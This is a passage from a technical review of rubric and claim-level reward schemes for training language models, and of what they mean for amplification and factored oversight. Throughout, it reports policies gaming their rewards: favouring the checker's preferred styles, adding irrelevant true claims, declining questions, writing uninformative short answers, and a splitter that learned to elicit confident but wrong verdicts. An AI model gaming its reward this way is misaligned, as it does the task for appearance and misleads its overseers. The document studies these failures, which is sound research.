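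A competing explanation for the finding in the paper's title is that the rubrics leave out important ways to fail. Mahmoud and colleagues gave this explanation for a similar reversal, in which judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model. The table supports both explanations. Grouping the original criteria recovered 8.9 points. Adding a single criterion, that the response should answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking, recovered 8.2 even though the reward was still a weighted sum. The paper doesn't count the added criterion as part of its method because it covers nearly the same things as the clinicians' criteria.

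Every version in the table also remained well below the untrained model on appropriateness. The researchers attribute ProRubric's shortfall to still adding up the dimensions, which means extra material still raises the reward. But the version with one score for the whole list adds nothing up and fell just as far short, so addition can be only part of the explanation.

The size of the loss depends on the judge and the subject. Appropriateness fell by 8 points instead of 28 when the judge came from the same family as the training checker. On a more general measure of appropriateness, the weighted sum lowered scores by 11 points in science and 7 in dialogue but raised them by 16 in writing. Reinforcement learning also seems to contribute more to the loss than the rubric does. When the researchers fine-tuned the untrained model on a public dataset of responses, each the highest-scoring of six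 on the rubric, appropriateness rose to 66.3 and coverage was about the same as ProRubric's.

### Making verdicts depend on one another

Some developers keep separate marks but limit how far a high mark can make up for a low one. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, the reward drops to zero if the response fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. One mistaken mark can then wipe out the credit for a good response. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* compared a weighted sum with a strict gate, which cancels the credit for a criterion when another criterion it depends on fails. Averaged over three benchmarks, a Qwen model scored 66.4 with the sum and 64.0 with the gate.

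The paper's own method, GEAR, reduces the credit instead of cancelling it, and scored 72.6. For example, the checker might be 90 percent confident that a response uses evidence well but only 30 percent confident that its facts are sound, where the first criterion depends strongly on the second. GEAR keeps a fifth of the credit for using evidence well if the facts are wrong, so that criterion counts as 0.9 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2), or about 0.40. The dependencies have to be marked before training, so GEAR can't account for one that appears only in a particular answer.

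Even a plain mean may not weigh criteria equally. Many judges return a degree of confidence instead of a yes or no, and meeting some criteria changes that score more than meeting others. If satisfying a format rule raises the score by 24 and being tactful raises it by 4, format has six times the influence. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, found that equalising the criteria's influence didn't help. With a Mistral model as judge, the raw scores put 75.3 percent of response groups in exactly the right order. This fell to 70.3 percent when the researchers used the true labels to equalise influence. Rescaling a criterion that the judge can barely assess also magnifies the noise in its scores. Reducing every score to yes or no was far worse, at 31.4 percent, largely because so many responses tied. Limiting how far any one criterion can separate two responses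 worked better.

Rubric Response Theory, the method of Yazdani and colleagues that treats criteria like exam questions, assumes that a response of quality *z* passes criterion *j* with probability

*P*ⱼ = Φ(*a*ⱼ(*z* − *b*ⱼ))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1. The difficulty *b*ⱼ is the quality at which a response has an even chance of passing, and *a*ⱼ sets how sharply the chance rises around that point. A small network predicts both numbers from the prompt and the criterion's wording, and training keeps updating it. The reward is the most probable value of *z* given all the passes and failures, starting from the assumption that quality follows a bell curve.

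In an invented case, three criteria have difficulties −1, 0 and 1, every *a*ⱼ is 1, and the starting curve has mean 0 and variance 1. A response that fails only the hardest criterion gets a reward of about 0.34, and one that fails only the easiest gets about 0.25, while a mean would give both 0.67. Failing the easiest criterion lowers the reward more because a good response seldom fails an easy one.

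The method therefore measures how much a mark reveals about quality rather than how much the criterion matters. If the emergency referral were the hardest of the three criteria and a reminder to drink fluids the easiest, the response without the referral would get the higher reward. The model also assumes that marks are independent once quality is known. In Yazdani and colleagues' data, quality accounted for 73 to 85 percent of the statistical dependence between pairs of criteria, and the remaining dependence was greatest between similarly worded criteria.

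The method's 1.7-point gain over a weighted sum didn't carry over to the other two trained policies, where the differences were −0.2 and +0.1. In simulations, the method preserved the correct training signal better than a simple count when the checker's errors fell on particular criteria. The simple count did slightly better when the checker was lenient towards longer responses, a bias that a policy can easily exploit.

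### Which failures belong to the formula

When easy successes outweigh important failures, the fault is mainly in the formula. An overseer that read the marks and understood them wouldn't have to let a reminder about fluids make up for a missing referral. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* and earlier work by Gunjal and colleagues tested a single score over the whole list, and the results suggest that a model can do better than a sum. But in both cases the judge read the response itself alongside the criteria. Amplification needs an overseer that can judge well from the subanswers, and neither experiment tested a model that read only the separate verdicts.

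A single score also makes learning harder. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) argues informally that when a judge compares two responses on a whole rubric of *K* equally weighted criteria, the signal about any one criterion shrinks roughly with 1/*K*² because the other criteria obscure it. With ten criteria, a real improvement in originality might hardly affect the result. Separate verdicts keep that information, which is a reason to improve how an overseer combines them before giving them up.

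MontageLie is a more serious problem for factored evaluation because the information is lost before the verdicts are combined. An overseer that receives 20 reports of "supported" can't work out the order of events from them. It would have to ask about the order, and nothing in the reports would prompt it to. The original proposal allows such questions, so the result doesn't refute it. But someone has to see that the question is needed without having read the whole text, and Ought's claim about the film and the ban in China got through because of the same difficulty.

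A more thoughtful overseer would not get rid of systematic errors either. If copies of one model answer every subquestion, they are likely to share weaknesses, and the overseer may receive the same false answer each time it asks. Ought could treat a few very low ratings from its human judges as a warning, but copies that make the same mistake will agree with one another.

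## Claim-by-claim checking compared with checking the whole response

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained models with either a whole-response check or a claim-level reward. The claim-level reward was a version of the VeriScore reward from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, by a different team (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues). The whole-response check reduced factual errors more and did less damage to the quality of the models' answers. If splitting a response into claims is what makes an overseer reliable, the whole-response check should have produced the worse reward.

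### One reading and one verdict

The whole-response reward is called Binary RAR, short for binary retrieval-augmented reward. Its training prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models, and GPT-4.1 picked out those that called for checkable facts. Before training, the researchers searched Google using the answer already in the collection and stored up to ten web pages for each prompt. Training then repeated four steps:

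1. The policy writes eight responses to a prompt.
2. For each response, a keyword search picks the eight most relevant passages from the stored pages, each up to 512 tokens long.
3. The checker, Qwen3-32B, reads the prompt, the response and the passages together and looks for contradictions.
4. The response earns 1 if the checker finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any.

A statement that the passages don't mention costs nothing. "I don't know" also earns 1, because it contradicts nothing.

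The experiments trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B with GRPO. For the VeriScore reward, Qwen3-32B extracted the claims and checked each one. Binary RAR was two to four times faster because it skipped the extraction and read the documents once. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B. Long-form errors are the percentage of claims that documents don't support, averaged over biographies and descriptions of mostly obscure subjects. Short-form errors are the percentage of questions answered wrongly when the model is allowed to decline to answer.

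| Training | Long-form errors | Short-form errors | AlpacaEval | Average of ten skill tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9 | 60.6 | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| Imitating the most precise responses | 60.9 | 60.2 | 55.7 | 61.2 |
| DPO on pairs ranked by precision | 53.4 | 57.2 | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| Quality rating without documents | 65.4 | 58.4 | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| VeriScore reward | 40.6 | 42.3 | 42.2 | 59.6 |
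| Binary RAR | 37.5 | 27.6 | 53.9 | 62.2 |

Binary RAR's lead on long answers is small and comes almost entirely from the biographies, where its error rate was 45.8 percent, against 51.7 percent for the VeriScore reward. On the other test the two were nearly equal, at 29.2 and 29.5 percent. The lead was larger for Qwen3-4B (37.7 against 46.9 percent). The difference is clearer on AlpacaEval, where a judge compares answers to general requests. Qwen3-8B's score fell by more than 12 points with the VeriScore reward and by less than one with Binary RAR.

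To measure long-form errors, GPT-4.1 split the responses into claims and GPT-4.1-mini checked each one. The whole-response reward did better on this test than the claim-level reward, which also checks claims one by one. But the test gives no credit for detail, which helps a policy that writes less.

Using the quality rating as the reward raised long-form errors from 61.9 to 65.4 percent, but this is weak evidence about checking facts without documents. The judge in that run rated overall quality from 0 to 10, and factual accuracy was at most one part of the rating. In an example from Chen, Asai and colleagues, correcting a factual error raised the judge's score by only 0.1.

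### What the policy learned to leave out

After training with Binary RAR, the average biography shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, while the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. Errors fell from about 21 per biography to 5, mostly because the policy dropped claims it had been getting wrong.

The trained model was also selective about which questions it answered. On PopQA, a set of short questions about more and less famous subjects, it declined 55.2 percent of the time, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22.3 to 40.2 percent. On GPQA it declined 27.5 percent of the time, and accuracy on the rest rose from 49.4 to 60.9 percent. It lost some correct answers by declining, and on PopQA the share of all questions it got right fell from about 20 to 18 percent. When the researchers made it answer every question, it was right 20.6 percent of the time, compared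 with 20.2 before training, so training hadn't reduced how many it could answer correctly.

Since declining always earns full marks, a policy could decline everything. A penalty for drifting away from the untrained model discourages this. Training maximises the reward minus *β* times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the original ones. In theory, the best policy under this penalty gives each response a probability proportional to

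(original probability) × *e*^(*r*/*β*)

where *r* is the response's reward. With a reward of only 0 or 1, every response that passes gets the same boost, so a detailed answer that passes loses no ground to a bland one that also passes. A graded reward keeps moving probability towards whatever scores slightly higher, including responses that score higher only because of their style. This may explain much of Binary RAR's gentleness towards general quality, and it would hold just as well if the checker had split the response first.

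The boost still favours short answers, because they pass more often. If each claim independently has a 5 percent chance of drawing a contradiction, a response with 5 claims passes 77 percent of the time and one with 30 claims only 21 percent. When Chen, Asai and colleagues set *β* to 0.001 in a separate test, the policy wrote very short, uninformative responses with few errors, and its AlpacaEval score dropped. Raising *β* to 0.003 prevented this. Yet they used 0.001 for the main Qwen3-8B run and 0.003 for Qwen3-4B. They don't say which model they used in the separate test, but the safe value presumably differs between models.

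### The comparison that is missing

Chen, Asai and colleagues tried three other versions of the reward, and each gave a worse balance between accuracy and general quality. They conclude that Binary RAR works because it evaluates the whole response and gives a binary reward. The table shows what each version changed, and its last row is a version they did not report.

| Reward | What the checker judges | What it looks for | Score |
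|---|---|---|---|
| Binary RAR | Whole response | Contradiction | 0 if there is any, otherwise 1 |
| Rating-based RAR | Whole response | Contradiction | 0 to 10 |
| VeriScore | Each claim | Support | Share supported |
| Binary VeriScore | Each claim | Support | 1 if the share reaches a half, otherwise 0 |
| Conflict-only VeriScore | Each claim | Contradiction | Share not contradicted |
| Missing version | Each claim | Contradiction | 0 if there is any, otherwise 1 |

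The first two rows are a fair test of the binary score because the same model answered nearly the same question in both. The version with a 0–10 scale did worse because the policy learned which writing styles the checker scored higher.

No two rows in the table differ only in whether the response is checked whole or claim by claim. Despite its name, Binary VeriScore gives full marks to a response with 9 unsupported claims out of 20, and it looks for support, while Binary RAR looks for contradictions. Conflict-only VeriScore also looks for contradictions, but it gives partial credit, and the policy raised its score by adding true but less relevant statements. The table lacks an all-or-nothing version of Conflict-only VeriScore, which would have removed that incentive because another true claim cannot improve a reward that is already 1. The evidence for half of the researchers' conclusion is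 therefore good, but the half about checking the response whole is untested.

Whether a reward checks for support or for contradiction may matter more than whether it splits the response into claims. People found that 3 percent of VeriScore's claims were contradicted and 55 percent were supported. If those chances applied independently to each claim, a 20-claim response would avoid contradiction 54 percent of the time, but all its claims would be supported only about six times in a million. Responses would almost never receive an all-or-nothing reward based on support. Checking for contradictions makes such a reward workable, but it lets through invented claims that no document contradicts.

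The two rewards also used different amounts of evidence. Binary RAR's checker received at most eight passages of 512 tokens for the whole response, or about 4,100 tokens. The VeriScore checker received four passages of 256 tokens for each claim, or about 30,700 tokens for a response with 30 claims, though many of those tokens were probably repeated. Binary RAR did better with less evidence, which makes its result more impressive, but a checker with less evidence will also miss more contradictions and pass more responses.

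Two further differences put the VeriScore reward at a disadvantage. It appears to have lacked the relevance bonus that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had used to protect the general quality of answers, which may explain the drop on AlpacaEval. Training with it also lasted 1,000 steps instead of 2,000, because the researchers stopped any run that lost more than 10 percent on one of the skill tests. More steps might have reduced factual errors further, but would probably have lowered quality further too.

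Binary RAR does not remove decomposition completely either. Its prompt tells the checker to "examine each factual claim" and compare it with the search results. But the checker no longer judges each claim in isolation, much like a judge who reads a whole rubric and gives one mark. The checker can also look for mistakes in how claims relate to each other. The prompt lists false causes and events in the wrong order among the errors to find, and separate checks had missed this kind of reordering in MontageLie.

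Luo and colleagues tested Binary RAR alongside the VeriScore reward and found almost no difference. The scores are again VeriScore's combination of precision and recall, averaged over five benchmarks.

| Model | No training | VeriScore reward | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

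Each reward scored higher on two models, never by more than 0.7 points. The measure gives credit for detail, so it should favor Binary RAR less than a plain error rate would, but that does not explain the biography result. If Qwen3-8B had kept its correct claims and dropped most of its errors, as in the original experiment, its combined score would have risen clearly, but it rose only from 39.9 to 40.1. The large gain on biographies apparently did not carry over to this second run. This comparison also changes several things at once, the same ones as the first.

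### Splitting a claim with the evidence held fixed

Experiments without training can control more of these differences. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, studied 399 complicated rumours posted on Twitter during five breaking news events. GPT-3.5 split them into 1,169 sub-claims. Human annotators then marked each sub-claim true, false or unverified, and highlighted the sentences in news articles that settled it.

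One post said that a Germanwings jet carrying 148 people had crashed in southern France on its way from Barcelona to Düsseldorf. Three of its four sub-claims are true, but the number of people is false, since 150 were on board. The dataset still counts the post as true because the number is a minor detail in a report about the crash. Any rule that rejects a claim when one part is false would wrongly reject this post.

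Qwen3-14B judged each rumour from a prompt containing either the whole claim with all the evidence, or the claim with its sub-claims. When the prompt included sub-claims, the researchers either repeated all the evidence after each one or gave each one only its own highlighted sentences. They also varied whether the prompt included a verdict on each sub-claim and where that verdict came from. The scores are macro-F1, which balances precision and recall, counts true and false rumours equally, and has a maximum of 1.

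| What the model saw | Verdicts on sub-claims | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole claim, all evidence | – | 0.564 |
| Sub-claims, all evidence repeated | From annotators | 0.587 |
| Sub-claims, each with its own evidence | From annotators | 0.627 |
| Sub-claims, all evidence repeated | None | 0.581 |
| Sub-claims, each with its own evidence | None | 0.549 |
| Sub-claims, all evidence repeated | From Qwen3-14B | 0.434 |
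| Sub-claims, each with its own evidence | From Qwen3-14B | 0.596 |

Akhter and colleagues conclude that splitting helps only when each part has its own evidence and a reliable verdict. When both conditions were met, the score rose by 0.063, far too much to be due to chance. When the same evidence was repeated for the parts, the gain could have been due to chance, even with correct verdicts.

The best result relied heavily on the annotators, who had already answered every subquestion. Without their verdicts, giving each part its own evidence produced a lower score than not splitting the claim at all. When Qwen3-14B supplied the verdicts, the score was 0.032 higher than for the unsplit claim, but the standard deviation across runs was 0.036, and people had still chosen the evidence. This gives some support to the central idea of amplification, that an overseer with good subanswers judges better,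 but much less reason to think that today's checkers can produce those subanswers themselves.

Two other datasets had no highlighted evidence, so the researchers could test only splitting with repeated evidence and no verdicts. On 163 claims about COVID-19, the score fell from 0.737 to 0.725, which could be chance. On 1,181 claims with several sources each, it fell from 0.755 to 0.688, a drop too large to attribute to chance.

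The kind of mistake a checker made also mattered. Akhter and colleagues compared Qwen3-14B's verdicts on sub-claims with those of a much smaller network trained for the task. The small network was worse overall. It answered "unverified" for 35 percent of sub-claims, against 16 percent for Qwen, and caught only 4 percent of the false ones, against 31 percent. But when each sub-claim had its own evidence, final judgements based on the small network's verdicts were nearly as good as those based on Qwen's, at 0.584, though they varied widely between runs. A model that combines verdicts can work around an "unverified", but a confident mistake may mislead it. VeriScore puts undecided and contradicted claims in the same category, so the reward formula cannot treat them differently.

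All these versions put the sub-claims into a single prompt for the final judgement, so they do not test a panel of judges who each see one part. *MiniCheck* (2024) comes closer. In one experiment, a checker judged each part of a claim separately against the same document, and the claim passed only if every part did. Splitting claims into two to four facts barely changed GPT-4's accuracy and had mixed effects on smaller specialised checkers, but it cost two to four times as much. GPT-4 is an old model, but a newer one would handle a claim with four facts even more easily without splitting it.

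### How finely to split

A claim with two facts may be easier to check than either fact alone, because each supplies context for the other. Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, tested this by repeatedly merging FActScore's single facts in pairs, up to 16 facts in one claim. They also split facts further, turning "The String is a collection of poetry" into fragments such as "String exists". They then measured the confidence of different checkers as the gap between the probabilities each gave to "true" and "false". Across their tests, confidence had a correlation of 0.88 with accuracy.

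The best claim size differed between checkers. With retrieved documents, confidence was highest on single facts for Llama-3-8B, on pairs for an older 7-billion-parameter Llama, and on groups of four for a small T5 model trained on FActScore's data. A fixed instruction to extract atomic facts therefore won't suit every checker.

Lu and colleagues used this to train a small network that decides whether to split each claim again. Each split divides a claim in two, and either half can be split further. The network earns a reward when the checker's confidence rises. This is closer to Ought's scheme than a flat list of claims is, because the depth of splitting depends on what the checker can handle.

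The checker's confidence was an unreliable guide to its accuracy. On two- and four-fact claims from Perplexity, an AI search service, accuracy was on average 12 percentage points higher than with existing ways of splitting claims. On four-fact claims from ChatGPT, with retrieved documents, the checker was slightly more confident than with FActScore's method, but its accuracy fell from 84 to 65 percent. The network had learned to produce questions that the checker answered confidently, whether or not the answers were correct. Lu and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to a checker too weak for the harder ChatGPT claims.

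Splitting a response too finely also does harm. Later researchers cite *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2025) for the finding that excessive splitting and lost context damage both the search for evidence and the final verdict. Lu and colleagues report that the paper also found that splitting helps weak checkers more than strong ones. This is encouraging for factored evaluation, which is meant for limited judges.

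*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) includes some of Hu, Long and Wang's figures. On long answers from Microsoft's chatbot, FActScore's method produced 73 claims per answer, and the overall verdicts had a balanced accuracy of 50.2 percent, no better than guessing. VeriScore's coarser method produced 28 claims per answer and reached 52.2 percent. On shorter ChatGPT answers, FActScore's method reached 53.9 percent and VeriScore's 59.6 percent.

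Magomere and colleagues trained a model to do the splitting, with a reward that combined the accuracy of the checker's verdicts and a checklist for well-formed claims. Averaged over six test settings, a middling number of claims worked best:

| Method of splitting | Average claims per input | Macro-F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 22.9 | 65.5 |
| VeriScore, same splitting model | 8.3 | 69.8 |
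| Magomere and colleagues | 8.1 | 71.8 |
| Lu and colleagues | 1.7 | 65.9 |

Every method in the comparison does some splitting, and the one in the last row comes closest to doing none. On the long chatbot answers, it accepted almost everything and caught only 8 percent of those that should have failed, compared with 50 percent for Magomere and colleagues' splitter. Magomere and colleagues suggest that a search based on a large piece of text rarely finds the passage that refutes one detail in it. The last row also used a different checker, which may explain some of the gap.

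When Magomere and colleagues dropped the checklist and rewarded the splitter only for correct verdicts and a valid format, it produced fewer and coarser claims. Its score rose on biographical sentences like those in its training data, but on the shorter ChatGPT answers it fell from 68.6 percent to between 58.9 and 64.9 percent, depending on how the reward measured accuracy.

If the claims are roughly the right size, other faults in the splitting may matter little. *VetScore* (2026), a system for checking answers about animal medicine, introduced faults such as slight changes of meaning or unclear pronouns in 11 of the 120 splits its developers inspected. Correcting them by hand changed scores by an average of 0.07 in the affected passages and less than 0.01 across the full sample.

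### When the extra checks are worth paying for

The extra work of searching for and judging each claim separately is easiest to justify when the claims need different documents. Suppose a biography gets one patent date wrong among 30 otherwise accurate statements. A search based on the full text will mostly return pages about the person's life, and the patent record may not be among the top eight passages. A search for the patent claim alone is much more likely to find it. ProgramFC, a fact-checking system that *CREDENCE* (2026) describes as more accurate than checking claims whole, runs a separate search for each subquestion. When one document is enough to check every claim, as in MiniCheck's tests, splitting adds work without a clear benefit.

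Separate verdicts are also useful when nearly every response contains an error. An all-or-nothing check then gives every response in a GRPO group the same 0, while the share of supported claims still distinguishes a response with two errors from one with ten. Chen, Asai and colleagues had a similar problem with DPO. They did not build preference pairs from Binary RAR, because its 0-or-1 scores left too few usable comparisons on many prompts.

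The most important case for factored evaluation is a response too long for the checker to read with its evidence, and Binary RAR did not test anything close to that. Qwen3-32B could easily read a biography and eight passages at once, so the experiment removed splitting from a task that didn't require it. The long chatbot answers in Magomere and colleagues' tests are a little closer, at around 30 claims each. No splitting method exceeded 57 percent balanced accuracy on them, and the tests had no unsplit baseline to show whether one careful reading would have done better.

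## Checkers that look things up and checkers that reason

Checking claims one at a time had its clearest advantage when each claim needed its own document. Some of that advantage comes from the documents rather than from splitting the answer into claims. A checker that has just read a hospital's history can correct a policy writing from memory, even if it reasons no better. A checker's advantage can come from having facts the policy lacks or from reasoning better about the same facts. One way to tell which is to give the policy the checker's documents and ask it to check its own answer. If it now finds its mistakes, the checker's advantage came from the documents.

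Amplification depends on reasoning. The copies that help the overseer have no information that the model lacks, so if ten copies do better than one, it is because they did more reasoning. Amplification needs no answer key, so it could in principle keep working on questions where nobody has one. A claim-level reward that relies on search results could work well even if amplification could not do this.

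### One claim and a search engine

Take the claim "Bellevue Hospital opened in 1736." The pipeline that Magomere and colleagues used to test their claim splitter is typical of checkers that look things up:

1. A program searches for text related to the claim.
2. The search returns the closest matches, either five passages from Wikipedia or ten Google results.
3. A 7-billion-parameter model, trained to compare claims with documents, estimates the probability that this text supports the claim.
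4. The claim passes if the probability is high enough. In the tests on single sentences, a sentence passes only if all its claims do.

Only the third step takes any judgement, and for most claims the checker just has to recognise a paraphrase. For example, a passage might say that the hospital "received its first patients in 1736", and the checker has to see that this is the event the claim describes.

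*VetScore* suggests that checking a claim against a short excerpt takes little inference. It asked experts and models whether excerpts averaging 128 characters supported claims about animal medicine. Turning off reasoning in Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash lowered the correlation between its verdicts and the experts' only from 0.790 to 0.775. For Gemma 4 31B, a fairly small open model, the correlation stayed at 0.730. In the main comparison, Gemma did almost as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, at 0.724 against 0.745. The task is not trivial, though, since two other open models of about 30 billion parameters reached only 0.447 and 0.398.

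Checkers of this kind make mistakes when the match is only approximate. In an error analysis, Magomere and colleagues found that their checker sometimes accepted outdated evidence, or passed a compound claim when the text supported only part of it. A better checker could avoid such errors, but other difficulties depend on what people have written down, as these examples show (the last two are invented).

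| Claim | What a search can find | What the checker has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Bellevue Hospital opened in 1736 | A page with the date | Recognise a paraphrase |
| Bellevue is 15 years older than Pennsylvania Hospital | Two pages, each with one founding date | Find both pages and subtract |
| A certain nurse joined the staff in 1911 | Nothing, because the only record is in a paper archive | Admit that it can't tell |
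| Moving the pharmacy would cut the average wait by ten minutes | Nothing, because nobody has studied it | Work it out from floor plans and patient numbers |

The checker can't distinguish the true claim about the nurse from an invented one, so the score depends on each method's convention. VeriScore marks the claim unsupported, while Binary RAR passes it because nothing contradicts it. VetScore gives 0 to any passage that cites no source, whether or not the passage is true, without running the checker.

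The facts needed to compare the two hospitals are well documented, but there may be no single page that makes the comparison. A search for the whole sentence may return only Bellevue's history, which leaves the checker with one of the two dates it needs to calculate the difference. Researchers call such claims multi-hop because checking them means going from one document to another. Magomere and colleagues note that they did not test multi-hop claims.

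The pharmacy claim matters most for factored evaluation. If the policy worked it out correctly, the claim is useful and appears in no source, so a reward based on support would score it like a fabrication. Christiano and colleagues had this kind of work in mind with their example of a public transit system. A search can confirm what a kilometre of track cost in another city, but not whether a new plan suits this city, because nobody has written that down yet. An overseer's success at checking biographies against Wikipedia is therefore weak evidence that it could judge the plan.

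### A judge that has read the source

*Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* relies on a difference in information. Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory started with roughly 100,000 scientific and technical documents. They used GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to turn them into about 100,000 questions, each with a source passage and a rubric of 5 to 10 weighted criteria. Each criterion lists the elements an answer must contain and the keywords to expect, and includes a scoring guide.

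During training, the policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, receives only the question. The judge, the smaller GPT-OSS-20B, receives the question, the response, the rubric and the passage, and scores all the criteria at once. The paper compares the judge to an examiner with an answer key. Each training step used 64 questions with 32 responses to each, so the judge had to score 2,048 responses before every update.

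On questions held back from training, the untrained model scored 26.1 percent of the available marks. A version trained to imitate answers drawn from the same documents scored 41.8 percent, and the version trained with the rubric reward scored 71.7 percent. The researchers also ran four standard tests unrelated to the documents.

| Test | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 84.5 | 85.4 |
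| MATH (competition mathematics) | 50.1 | 52.9 |
| GPQA Main (difficult science) | 25.2 | 33.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (hardest part of GPQA) | 24.2 | 32.3 |

The gain on held-out questions is large, but the same judge supplied the reward and graded the test. By that judge's grades, the trained 8-billion-parameter model came close to GPT-OSS-120B, which had written the questions and rubrics. The small model is unlikely to have acquired nearly as much science, so it probably learned, at least in part, what these rubrics reward. The authors acknowledge that they can't rule this out and have no comparison with human graders.

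The four outside tests don't depend on the judge. But the untrained model did no better than guessing on GPQA's four-option questions, so some of the improvement may come from learning to give a usable answer. The gain on GPQA Diamond is 16 of 198 questions, and all 198 are also in GPQA Main. All the figures come from a single training run.

The design shows that a reward can use information the policy never sees. It provides much less evidence about whether an overseer can get better by thinking, because the judge rarely has to think. If a passage reports that an alloy cracked at 600 degrees and the rubric requires that temperature, the judge only has to find the number in the response, because the scientists who wrote the document had already determined it.

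### When information matters more than reasoning

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, more directly compared what checkers gain from looking things up with what they gain from reasoning. They gave 15 models claims that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, had rated on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire", asked for each claim's rating, and scored the answers by macro-F1.

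Without outside sources, the standard models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3. Models built to reason at length did little better. Where reasoning helped, it added 0.06 on average, and one Gemini model did slightly worse with it. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 but did not help Gemini models, which rarely cited any source. When the researchers supplied summaries of PolitiFact's own articles, the best standard model reached 0.90. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that the main limitation is access to the right information, not how models reason about it.

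The summaries, however, included PolitiFact's verdict. The right summary was among the top three search results 96 percent of the time, so a model could usually find it and copy the rating. Even without the summaries, GPT-4o with web search linked to the PolitiFact article in question in 46 percent of its answers. The rating scale also makes reasoning look weak, because the line between "Mostly true" and "Half true" is partly PolitiFact's own convention, which a model can't work out by reasoning.

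To write a PolitiFact article, a journalist has traced the claim, found the relevant figures and weighed them, so a model that reads the article gets the benefit of that reasoning as well as the facts. As before, this works only if someone has already investigated the claim. The models in the study date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may reason about political claims much better.

### Claims that take some working out

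The results change when every checker receives the necessary documents, because the checkers can then differ only in how well they reason. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested checkers this way on examples from 14 datasets. It compared MiniCheck-7B, a small model trained to check claims against documents, with o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model that was also given nine worked examples.

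On the largest group of datasets, where most claims are simple, the small model was close behind, with a macro-F1 of 82.0 percent against 85.4. On HoVer, whose claims combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, it scored 74.9 against 85.3. On CoverBench, where the evidence includes financial tables and other awkward formats, it scored 59.3, not far above guessing, while o1 scored 75.1.

Seo and colleagues then trained a small checker of their own on chains of facts. To make a chain, a model took a fact from one Wikipedia page, wrote a question about it, answered the question from another page, and repeated these steps. Adding 25,200 such examples to the training data raised the checker's score from 75.6 to 81.0 on HoVer and from 58.5 to 66.0 on CoverBench. The checker had learned to combine facts, and surprisingly, it did equally well whether it wrote out its reasoning or answered at once.

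*Reasoning-CV* (Zheng and Lee, 2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to check a complex claim in a single piece of reasoning. GPT-4o first wrote explanations for claims, given their correct labels, and the small model learned to imitate about 50,000 of them. The small model then wrote an argument for each possible label on the same claim, such as "support" and "refute", and DPO trained it to prefer the argument for the correct label. The table shows macro-F1 on HoVer claims that need two, three or four articles, with all the relevant text supplied.

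| Checker | Two articles | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore's method, claim split into parts | 79.0 | 68.1 | 62.5 |
| MiniCheck-7B, claim split into parts | 78.4 | 61.7 | 53.1 |
| MiniCheck-7B, whole claim | 82.6 | 71.7 | 67.0 |
| Llama 8B, no further training | 74.2 | 67.2 | 66.4 |
| o1-preview | 83.3 | 78.7 | 79.6 |
| Reasoning-CV | 86.0 | 83.9 | 83.0 |

Splitting a claim and checking the parts separately becomes much less accurate as the number of articles grows, and with four articles MiniCheck-7B is close to guessing. It does better every time when it checks the whole claim. The invented claim "The hospital where the novelist died is older than Pennsylvania Hospital" suggests why. One of its parts is "The hospital is older than Pennsylvania Hospital", which nobody can check without knowing which hospital it was. An extractor can't fill in the name because the response never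 gives it.

This counts against splitting a claim into parts and checking them all at once. It counts less against amplification, where the overseer can wait for one answer before asking the next question. Reasoning-CV also decomposes the claim, prompting the model for up to ten steps, each as small as possible. Unlike in parallel checking, each step can use the results of earlier steps, but the steps are no longer isolated, since a single model reads everything.

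The Reasoning-CV figures call for some caution. The model had trained on about 18,000 other HoVer claims. On a collection of mostly simpler claims from sources it had not trained on, it scored 77.1, compared with 74.6 before training and 76.6 for MiniCheck-7B. Telling the untrained Llama to reason step by step lowered its average across the main tests from 70.9 to 67.8, so reasoning helped only after training. Zheng and Lee also did not use their checker as a reward, so their results don't show what a policy would learn from it.

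They also acknowledge that the model's reasoning does not help find evidence. A checker that searches in several steps is meant to combine reasoning with search. It searches for the whole claim, works out what is still uncertain, and searches again for that. For the comparison of the two hospitals, it would find Bellevue's founding date, see that it still needed Pennsylvania Hospital's, look that up and subtract. The second search depends on the result of the first, which makes this more like amplification than a list of independent look-ups. EAVer is a step in this direction because its checker chooses what to search for.

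*Fact in Fragments* (2025) argues that methods that alternate between searching and checking still struggle when a claim needs deeper reasoning, and that splitting the claim badly at the start causes errors in later steps. A possible remedy is to check the reasoning as well as the conclusion. *SAFE* (2026, unrelated to the 2024 tool of the same name) trains a checker to find invalid steps in reasoning over several documents and classify each mistake. The type of mistake determines what feedback the reasoning model gets. Its developers also had to remove test questions whose supplied passages didn't contain enough evidence to answer them. A model could have answered those correctly only by guessing or from memory, which would have looked like reasoning.

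### Taking the documents away

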